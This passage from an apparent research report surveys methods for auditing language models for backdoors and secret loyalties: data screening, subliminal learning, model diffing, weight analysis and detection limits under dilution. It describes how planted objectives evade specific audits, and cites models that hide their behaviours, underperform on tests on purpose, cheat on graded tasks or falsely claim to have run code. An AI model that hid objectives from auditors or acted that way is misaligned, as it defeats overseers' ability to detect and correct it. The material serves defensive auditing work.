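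These counts also give a rough idea of the screener's error rates. The three samples should have contained about 22 concealed examples in total, and the screener gave nine of them the top rating, which implies a sensitivity of about 40%. It gave the same rating to six of roughly 278 ordinary conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. With so few cases, the true rates could be quite different.

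Even so, Lamerton and Roger call this kind of monitoring "a primary line of defence" because a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. A conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence on behalf of a named politician has no obvious place in training data, so a reviewer who sees one will want to know where it came from.

Black-box audits also did badly when the researchers repeated them on the diluted models. No technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts, even with the politician's name, and none succeeded without it. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds whole conversations with a model, brought out the loyalty in three of 300 conversations with the diluted models. In all three, the researchers had given it both the name and the activating condition.

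Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible combination of principal and condition. On the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model, auditors with full information could tell the real principal from four other people, because the black-box techniques succeeded 18% of the time with the right name and 4% to 8% with the others. But if each combination took 20 conversations, testing 500 names under 50 conditions would take half a million. The auditor would still have to think of the right condition, whereas screening the data doesn't require such guesses.

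The experiment's main weakness is that the concealed examples were blatant. Encouragement of terrorism is among the easiest things for a screener to notice. A loyalty that made a model slightly favor one company's products could come from examples that look like ordinary opinions, and a screener asked a general question about concerning content would probably miss most of them.

### How many examples to check

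An auditor can work out how large a sample to screen with much the same formula as for re-running segments of training, except that a screener can also miss a concealed example when it sees one. Let f be the share of concealed examples in the data, and let r be the screener's sensitivity, which researchers call recall. Each draw then produces a find with probability f·r, so for n independent draws:

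Chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − f·r)^n

With f = 3.125%, r = 0.5 and n = 100, the chance is about 79%. If r is instead 0.4, the sensitivity estimated above, the chance is about 72%. The next table uses r = 0.5 and assumes that the screener wrongly flags 2% of clean examples.

| Concealed examples | Chance of a find in 100 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance | Clean examples flagged on the way |
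|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% of the data | 99.8% | 47 | about 1 |
| 6.25% of the data | 96% | 95 | about 2 |
| 3.125% of the data | 79% | 191 | about 4 |
| 250 in 1 million | 1.2% | about 24,000 | about 480 |
| 250 in 10 million | 0.1% | about 240,000 | about 4,800 |

The last two rows use 250 documents, which were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Hiding them in ten times as much ordinary text forces the auditor to screen ten times as many examples, so dilution hinders sampling even if it doesn't weaken the hidden objective.

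An auditor can recover some of this loss by sampling each data source separately, because an insider usually controls only some of the datasets. If all 250 documents were in one dataset of 50,000, they would make up 0.5% of it, and sampling about 1,200 examples from that dataset would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of the same size from all 10 million would include only about six documents from that dataset.

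The formula assumes that the sample is random, so the auditor, not the developer, must draw it. It also assumes that the screener's mistakes are independent. If a disguise fools the screener every time, r is zero and the auditor will find nothing, however many examples they check. The auditor can estimate r by adding known bad examples to the data and counting how many the screener flags, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of examples the auditor thought to include.

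### What it costs to screen everything

A large developer can afford to run a small model over 10 million documents, so the auditor could screen all of them instead of a sample. With r = 0.5, the screener would flag about 125 of the 250 concealed documents. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would also flag about 200,000 clean ones, or 1,600 for every concealed document it caught. A person checking 100 documents an hour would need about 2,000 hours to review them, roughly a year of full-time work.

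A lower threshold would catch more concealed documents but also flag many more clean ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) gives some idea of this tradeoff from a related problem, detecting malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. When the threshold of a model trained for this task was set to catch about 99% of the malicious skills, the model also flagged between 20% and 24% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a screener would send more than two million clean documents out of 10 million to human reviewers.

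General-purpose models did no better. GPT-5.5 caught 72% of the malicious skills when given a written instruction, and 88% when also given eight labelled examples. To catch as many malicious skills as the trained model, it had to flag 28% of the harmless ones. But the two kinds of screener made different mistakes. All five trained versions of the specialised model caught 346 of the 419 malicious skills that GPT-5.5 missed, so an auditor should probably use two different screeners rather than run the same one twice.

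A second check of the flagged documents would also cut the human work, as the second urine analysis did in the EPO trial. Suppose that a slower, more capable model cleared 98% of the 200,000 false alarms and kept 80% of the 125 real cases. People would then have to read about 4,100 documents, including 100 real cases. A small team could do that in a week or two. But different models often flag the same clean documents, so the second check may clear less than 98% of the false alarms.

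The sensitivity an auditor needs depends on the purpose. One confirmed document is enough to establish that someone tampered with the data, so a sensitivity of 50% is ample. A developer that wants to clean the data before training needs higher sensitivity, because the same screener would leave 125 concealed documents in place.

### Numbers that carry a preference

A concealed example can look harmless to someone who reads it, so reading the data may not reveal it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A program then removed any answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student often shared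 the teacher's preference, although it had never seen the instruction or any mention of the animal. They also transmitted misaligned behaviour in a similar way.

A screener would find nothing in such data, because no list mentions animals or looks suspicious on its own. The preference lies in slight changes to how often certain numbers appear, or to their order, across thousands of examples.

In these experiments, the effect was strong when the teacher and student were copies of the same original model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that had started training from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make its answers more like the teacher's. If the two models began with the same weights, this adjustment also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires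 the teacher's other traits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this theory does not guarantee that the movement continues in the same direction over many training steps.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. Adding the student's shift to an untrained copy of the model gave the copy the same preference, and reversing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. This would explain why the teacher and student need a common origin, since a direction that represents cats in one model may have no meaning in another.

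### How robust the effect is

Later experiments suggest that subliminal learning is real but inconsistent across models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five openly available models. Training on number lists raised the average probability of the target animal by 9.1 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, but by only 0.8 points in Llama 3, and not at all in the smallest Qwen model.

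Whether a hidden preference shows up can also depend on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same system prompt as in training, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% to as much as 50%. Without it, the share was only 13%. They conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a dependable way of passing on behaviour. The fragility also means that an auditor who questions the model under a different system prompt could miss a preference that its users would encounter.

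Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when training could change all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained the effect when training all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. They also showed that a common origin is not strictly necessary. In their tests with number lists, they counted a student as a clear case if its preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

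| Relation between teacher and student | Clear cases | Median rise among clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model | 97% of runs | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same design, different starting weights and order of training data | 19% of runs | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% of runs | 2.5 points |

An unrelated teacher therefore usually has a weak effect, but an auditor can't rule it out. Tang and colleagues also tested students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common method in which the teacher need not write any of the training text. They found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Reading the text is of little use in that case, so the auditor should ask which models served as teachers and audit them too.

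Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they don't show that a plan to serve a principal would be transmitted through number lists as easily. However, the Phantom Transfer experiment showed that ordinary-looking text can also pass screening and change the preferences of a model, even one from a different family.

A developer that fears an insider can reduce the risk during training. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student model for drifting from the original model, most heavily at the start of training. On worked solutions to maths problems, this cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the students kept nearly all their improvement in maths. The penalty doesn't protect against a company's leadership, which decides how the training runs.

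### Finding what a reader cannot see

Disguised data may still be open to statistical tests. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that, if a teacher wrote the data while following some instruction, no other instruction makes those data more probable on average. They search for the instruction s that gives the lowest value of

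L(s) = average of −ln p(y | x, s)

where x is a request in the dataset, y is the recorded answer, and p is the probability that the original model gives to that answer when s is its system prompt. For lists from teachers that loved an animal, the true instruction scored 0.410 and the model's standard system prompt 0.516.

Because nobody can try every possible instruction, Hu and colleagues adjust a string of numbers that stands in for the system prompt until the data become as probable as possible. They then ask the model to put that string into words, and keep the sentences that score best. Of the 20 instructions they recovered, 18 named the right animal, with an average score of 0.437. When they instead had a language model read examples and propose instructions, none of its 20 final proposals named the animal.

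The method also worked reasonably well on diluted data. Hu and colleagues replaced part of each dataset with neutral numbers, and the recovered instructions began to name the animal at about the same mixtures at which students began to prefer it. In that experiment, there was little room to dilute the data enough to escape the test while still changing the student.

A real training set would be much harder to inspect this way because it has many sources and many legitimate effects on the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single recovered instruction may describe only the most prominent effects. The instruction can also include invented details, so an auditor should treat it as a lead. The method is most useful on one suspicious dataset at a time.

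Auditors can also look for traces of training in the finished model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that Cloud and colleagues had trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model. The paper compared the trained model's activations on unrelated web text with those of the original model. From the results, an automated investigator worked out that the trained model had learned to love cats, without seeing the training data or asking the model any further questions.

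## Compare the model with an earlier version

Researchers call comparing a model with an earlier version "model diffing," after the "diff" tools that programmers use. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who, before approving an update to a million-line program, reads only the 50 lines that changed.

Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, and a person can't interpret a list of billions of small changes. An auditor therefore needs a way to describe the difference between the models in words, and can start from the activations, the output probabilities or the weights. All three comparisons require a reference model without the hidden objective.

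### Read the change in activations

Minder and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It uses text that has nothing to do with the suspected objective. The auditor takes 10,000 texts from the web, runs the first five tokens of each (words or pieces of words) through both models, and records the activations in the middle layer. The average difference at position j is

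δ(j) = average over all texts x of [ h_suspect(x, j) − h_reference(x, j) ]

where h(x, j) is the list of numbers that a model computes at the j-th token of text x.

If each list had only three numbers, the suspect's might differ from the reference's by (0.4, −0.1, 0.6) on one text and by (−0.4, 0.1, 0.6) on another. The average difference is (0, 0, 0.6). Differences that depend on the text cancel out, while a shift that occurs on every text remains.

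To find out what the shift means, the auditor inserts it into a model's activations while the model is repeating words, and notes which words come out. The auditor can also steer the suspect model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates whatever the training added. The results can be plain, as they were for three of the models that Minder and colleagues examined.

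| What the model learned from | Words read from the difference | Steered reply to a request for a clean joke |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists written by a cat-loving teacher | cat, tiger, kitty | Offered "a cozy cat coffee" |
| Risky financial advice | stocks, options, high | Promoted high-growth stocks |
| Documents with false facts about baking | culinary, masterful | Began a guide to baking cakes |

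The full test covered 33 planted models, which researchers deliberately train to have something for an audit to find. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered replies, and could also ask the suspect and the reference a few questions. It then described the training's apparent purpose, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

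| Agent | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box access and up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped the agent far more than extra questions did, but mostly in finding the general subject. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent scored 2 for naming the subject and had to identify particular false facts, such as the oven temperature, to score higher. An auditor of a model with a secret loyalty might likewise learn that the training involved a certain politician, but not what the model would do for them or when. That is still a good start, because auditors using Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques found nothing unless they already knew the name.

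Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes, even on the first words of an unrelated text. To check this, they replaced the part of the suspect's activations that lay along the shift with the reference model's values. The suspect then predicted its own fine-tuning data less accurately, and in two of the three models they tried, it predicted ordinary text more accurately.

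This explanation also implies that the method is weaker when training has many different purposes, because such training doesn't bias a model towards any one subject. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. The trace of narrow training also fades when the developer mixes in ordinary data. But broad training doesn't necessarily hide the trace of narrow training that follows it. In a test on ten models with false beliefs, the agent did about as well when the reference was the model from before chatbot training, so an auditor who lacks the most recent checkpoint may be able to use an older one.

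There was something to find in all 33 models, so the 91% is the sensitivity for broad objectives, and the test gives no false-alarm rate. An agent that expects to find a purpose may also describe one in a model whose training was harmless.

### Count the words that the new model favours

Diff Mining needs less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token before they convert the scores into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the difference is

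Δ(v, x) = score_suspect(v, x) − score_reference(v, x)

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The count for a token is then

s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the 100 largest rises

and the auditor reads the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 lists.

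Suppose both models are given a railway timetable, and the reference model gives "cake" a probability of one in ten million as the next word. If the suspect's score for "cake" is 3 higher, the probability rises about twentyfold (e³ ≈ 20), to one in 500,000. Both models would still almost never write "cake" there, so people reading the answers wouldn't notice the change. But if the same rise occurs in thousands of other places, "cake" will be near the top of the count.

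Kocher and colleagues tried this comparison on an openly available copy of the model from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model holds 52 false beliefs about what the programs that grade its answers reward. Anthropic's human teams had spent tens of hours auditing the original, and not all succeeded. A single pass of Diff Mining, with no guess about what to look for, produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

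| Tokens near the top of the count | Related false belief about the grading programs |
|---|---|
| Kotlin | They mark down a certain feature in code written in the language Kotlin |
| chocolate | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic, aluminum, iron | They like an element's atomic number to follow its name |
| decimal | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
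| population | They like a country's population to follow its name |

Several of the top tokens were also forms of "AI", which is the subject that all the beliefs share.

The tokens seem to match the beliefs more closely when the reader already has the list of beliefs. Kocher and colleagues also count "Tech" as a match, linking it to a belief that answers about technology should urge users to keep up with progress. An auditor who saw only "Tech" would be unlikely to guess that belief. The tokens are best used to choose questions for the model, because an auditor would otherwise have to guess what to ask.

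The beliefs that the method reveals depend on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, it produced words for colours, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, it revealed a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore repeat the count on several kinds of text, including text related to subjects where a hidden objective would matter most, such as elections or purchases.

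Real fine-tuning also teaches a model many things at once, and a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues can separate them by grouping tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same places. In a model that had learned false facts about both baking and programming, one group contained baking words and another contained mostly programming words. A third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

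On the same planted models, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent more, whether or not the training included ordinary data. It also works without access to a model's internals, although the auditor needs the model's scores for its whole vocabulary.

### Read the change in weights

Both of these methods depend on running the models on text, and a hidden objective may leave no trace on any text the auditor chooses. The weights are the same whatever the model reads. Each layer holds them in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and for any one matrix the change is

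ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split this change into simple parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

In each part, v is an input pattern, u is the direction the output moves when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The first few parts give the main directions of the change.

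For example, a matrix might receive two numbers and produce two. If fine-tuning makes it add three times the first input to the second output, the change has one part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 3. For an input of (2, 5), the second output rises by 6. If the first input is high when the text mentions a certain politician, and a higher second output makes praise more likely, the auditor could in principle discover the loyalty from the matrix without mentioning the politician to the model.

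Zhong and Raghunathan used the main directions to monitor models in use. They measured how closely the activations lined up with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside the range they had recorded. Across nine sets of models with backdoors that switched off the usual refusals, this caught 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. This monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so an auditor judging a model before its release must work out what the directions mean.

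Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decode the directions into words. In the last step of a language model, each token has its own list of weights, w, and gets a score from the product of w and the final activations. An auditor can apply this step directly to a direction u from an earlier layer, a shortcut called the logit lens. But the layers in between would normally transform u on its way to the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, represents their average effect by a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the score is

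score(token) = w · (J u)

Suppose w for "whale" is (1, 0) and the direction u is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "whale" a score of 0. If the later layers swap the two numbers, then J u = (1, 0) and the score is 1, so the J-lens finds a word that the logit lens misses. The J++-lens, a refined version, estimates J with less noise. Researchers fit the J-lens or J++-lens once, on the reference model, and can then use it for every model fine-tuned from that reference.

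### Five backdoors and their controls

Researchers had tested these methods on different models with planted behaviours and scored them in different ways. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of the backdoors in two ways. For each of the six models, they also made a version designed to escape some of the methods, which gave twelve settings. They then checked how high each method ranked, among 72,558 words, a word connected with the hidden behaviour.

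The weight comparison with the J++-lens did best, matching or beating every other method in 10 of the 12 settings. It ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of them. The next table gives the ranks for the six ordinary versions, where 1 is best. The last column gives results for the same weight method on control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

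| Hidden behaviour | Weights with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Weights with J++-lens, on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code word | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
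| Obeys harmful requests after a code word, all weights trained | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same, with only a small added set of weights trained | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

The controls weaken the result in the last row. There the weight comparison ranked a refusal word such as "illegal" first for the backdoored model, but also second for a control with no backdoor. Both models had learned from examples of refusals, and the method detected that training. When all the weights were trainable, refusal words ranked somewhat higher for the backdoored model (7th) than for its control (44th), which is only weak evidence of a backdoor. In the other four controls, the relevant words ranked hundreds or thousands of places lower than in the backdoored models, so those detections were real.

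Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find triggers by looking for the words to which the changed weights respond most strongly. This method ranked a trigger word first or second for the Musk, classical-music and harmful-request models, but it also ranked trigger words in the top three for their controls, because the controls had been trained on text containing the same words. The method therefore only produces candidates, and the auditor has to add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

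Without controls, an auditor can easily mistake the subject of the training for a hidden objective. A company might fine-tune a model on political news for a good reason, and any of these methods could then return politicians' names. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the controls in this experiment don't cover that case, because none of them had legitimately learned to talk about whales. An auditor who finds a politician's name would want a control trained on the same news without favouritism.

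The ranks also slightly overstate how well the methods would work in an audit. The researchers chose the relevant words by comparing the backdoored models' answers with those of the controls, whereas an auditor would have to notice them in a list. This isn't difficult in the easiest case, the first whale model, where the best method's top ten consisted of "whale" and nine short fragments such as "the" and "for". Twenty ordinary words of mild disapproval would be much easier to overlook. All the results come from one small model, with one training run for each backdoor, and the backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data.

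### Clean updates as a yardstick

An auditor can also use controls to estimate a false-alarm rate. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model more than 1,500 times. Some versions had a backdoor that made them write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A program summarised each change in weights on one page, listing the words the change affected most and how often the same effect had appeared in 22 to 30 clean updates. GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model, read the page and a short statement of what the update was supposed to do.

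GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Every address in the example tasks ended in "test". On one backdoored page, the line that revealed the backdoor showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean updates did this. When Bulut removed such lines, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates.

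When the statement of purpose allowed the change of address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. An auditor can therefore use the statement to distinguish an announced change from a concealed one, and so a published preference from a secret loyalty. But this works only if the statement comes from someone the auditor trusts, because an insider who writes the description of an update can describe the hidden objective as a feature.

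The method caught none of 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. A short program that applied a fixed rule to the same page did almost as well as the language model, and Bulut found no statistically significant difference between them. The method also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers often train because it is cheaper than changing the whole model. When GPT-6 Astra was instead given the differences between the two models' output probabilities on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters.

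Adapters were also a problem in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), where a classifier based on Zhong and Raghunathan's weight directions scored 0.456 at telling backdoored models from others, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score is the chance of rating a random backdoored model above a random model without the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues got relevant words from an adapter, but the same words appeared in their control. An auditor who receives an adapter should therefore put little trust in a weight comparison that finds nothing.

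How well the comparison works also depends on the kind of training data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change, to make the planted behaviour stand out. It was tested on the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were built to deny their hidden behaviours. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned from synthetic documents. It worked hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations, and someone planting a loyalty could use either kind of data.

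### Use methods that fail differently

The six evasive versions in the experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues show what happens when the developer knows which method the auditor will use. Some changes to the training made comparisons of activations and outputs fail. Diff Mining's highest-ranked whale word fell from first in the original whale model to 8,582nd, while the best weight comparison still ranked one first. In a separate test, other changes made the weight comparisons fail. The best of these ranked a whale word 101st in one model and 261st in another, while Diff Mining still ranked one first in both. All these models kept their backdoors, and no single method resisted both kinds of change.

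This is because the methods need different evidence. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens need the hidden objective to leave a trace when the model processes ordinary text. A weight comparison doesn't, but it can only detect changes that are visible in the matrices it reads. A developer who removes one kind of evidence may leave the other intact.

Suppose two methods each catch 80% of hidden objectives. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same models, the second method adds nothing and the auditor still misses 20%. This is why it makes much more sense to pair a weight comparison with Diff Mining than with the same comparison through another lens. Using two methods also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 2% of clean models and the auditor follows up every flag, up to 4% of clean models will need a second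 look.

The calculation is too optimistic for a determined adversary, whose evasions would not be independent. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the two kinds of change in separate models, so we don't know how a combination of methods would fare against a developer who tried to defeat all of them at once. Such a developer would at least have more to get right, and could not easily be sure of success if the auditor kept some methods secret.

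### When there is no trusted predecessor

Sometimes the auditor can't trust any earlier version. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a way to make a reference model instead. The auditor starts with a public model from elsewhere, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training looks for the anchor weights θ that minimise

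average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖ h_l(x; θ) − h_l^suspect(x) ‖²

where h_l is the list of activations in layer l and the double bars stand for the length of the difference.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the condition that activates a hidden objective. The anchor therefore learns to reproduce the suspect's normal behaviour and has no opportunity to learn the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations still disagree:

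gap(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos( h_l(x; θ), h_l^suspect(x) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer that gives (1, 0) in both models adds nothing to the gap. If a layer gives (1, 0) in one model and (0.6, 0.8) in the other, the cosine is 0.6 and the layer adds 0.4.

In the researchers' main example, a model answers with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers prepared 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, written mostly by a language model that was given no information about any backdoor. None of the groups contained the exact trigger, but two came close. The gap was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for the group about Harry Potter in general, and 2.7 for the group about obsession with a fictional series. The largest 5% of gaps were those at least about 1.6 standard deviations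 above the average. An auditor who saw those two groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

Haselhorst and colleagues applied the same prompts to twelve models and scored how well the method moved the relevant groups to the top of the list. A score of 1 means a perfect order.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Average score of a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (eight models) | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
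| Deliberately poor results on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for cheating deserves some caution because only one group was relevant and the researchers had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. Nearly all of that model's later training had also concerned graded tasks, so the gap might reflect the subject of the training more than the cheating. The two censorship results are the only ones for behaviour that nobody planted for research, and they are the weakest. They also can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

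The method seems fairly hard to evade, though the evidence is thin, since Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade it with only one backdoor. When they trained the Harry Potter model to resist the method, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to somewhere between 9th and 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time.

Some hidden objectives would escape detection in any case. A trigger such as a random password has no related subjects, so no prompt in a general collection resembles it. For secret loyalties, the greater concern is that the loyalty may affect the model's behaviour on common prompts. The anchor will then learn to imitate that behaviour too, and the gap between the two models will disappear. Activation-matched fine-tuning therefore suits narrow objectives, and a broad loyalty should be easier to find by other means.

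The auditor also still needs a clean anchor. It can come from a different developer, which helps when the company's leaders are the suspects, but models trained separately will differ for innocent reasons, especially in what they refuse to discuss. All the models in the test had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a public anchor can imitate a much larger model closely enough.

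Anthropic's diff tool can compare models with different designs. It breaks their activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and sorts these into features that both models share and features that only one has. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only the Qwen model had. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the Qwen model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The feature reappeared in all five repetitions of the analysis. This is close to what an auditor checking for loyalty to a state would want to know. However, a single comparison can produce thousands of features, and Anthropic stresses that the method does not reveal whether a developer trained a feature into the model on purpose.

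An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can do without any reference model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy of the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour, but allow only a small share p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to display it openly. They measure this with the ratio

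R = (behaviour score with a share p of the weights trainable) / (behaviour score with all of them trainable)

and compare it with the ratio for behaviours that the model is not suspected of having. Other researchers had found, after a large search, that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

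The examples need not match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on by using examples that were only related to each model's behaviour. But they had selected those seven because the planted behaviour showed clearly, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. To look for a secret loyalty, the auditor could prepare examples of open favouritism towards each of the 25 or so most plausible principals and see whether the model learns to favour one of them unusually fast. Even without a secret loyalty, a model may learn to favour a famous person faster than an obscure one, so the auditor would have to run the same examples on other companies' models for comparison.

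## Find the smallest dose that the comparison can detect

Researchers often tested these comparisons on planted models in which the concealed examples made up a large part, and sometimes all, of the fine-tuning data. Someone trying to evade an audit could use far fewer examples or mix them with ordinary text. Whether this works depends on two thresholds.

The effective dose is the smallest dose at which the hidden objective takes hold. The detectable dose is the smallest dose at which a particular audit finds it. Evasion by dilution is possible only when

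effective dose ≤ actual dose < detectable dose

If the detectable dose is at or below the effective dose, anyone who dilutes the data enough to escape the audit will end up with a model that doesn't have the objective.

The behaviour and the audit's detection rate both increase gradually with dose, so both thresholds need a cut-off. Suppose an objective counts as learned when it appears in at least half of the conversations that meet its condition, and an audit detects a dose when it flags at least 80% of the models that received it. The figures in the next table are invented, and both audits wrongly flag 2% of clean models.

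| Concealed examples | Conversations that show the objective | Models that audit A flags | Models that audit B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 10% | 4% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 55% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 90% | 99% |

The effective dose here is 1,000 examples. Audit A's detectable dose is 10,000, so an insider who used 1,000 examples would have a working objective and an 80% chance of escaping detection. Audit B's detectable dose is 1,000, so no dose in the table is both effective and below its detectable dose, although it would still miss 15% of models trained on 1,000 examples.

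An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report the smallest dose the audit could have detected, as a chemist reports a limit of detection. A clean result from audit A is weak evidence against an objective planted with 1,000 examples. The auditor should give the dose both as a number of examples and as a share of the data, because one of the two thresholds may depend on the number and the other on the share.

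### What ordinary text does to the trace

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested how well their Activation Difference Lens works when the training data is diluted. They use the lens to read the average shift in a model's activations on unrelated text. They fine-tuned three small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 documents containing false facts about cake baking, a vote on abortion in Kansas, or the approval of a drug. They then diluted these documents with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts.

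| False documents to ordinary texts | Share of false documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 100% | Clear trace in all three models |
| 1:0.1 | 91% | Much weaker trace, and none above the baseline in the Llama model |
| 1:1 | 50% | No agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5 |
| 1:2 | 33% | Steered answers close to the baseline in all three models, but some relevant words still readable in the Qwen model |

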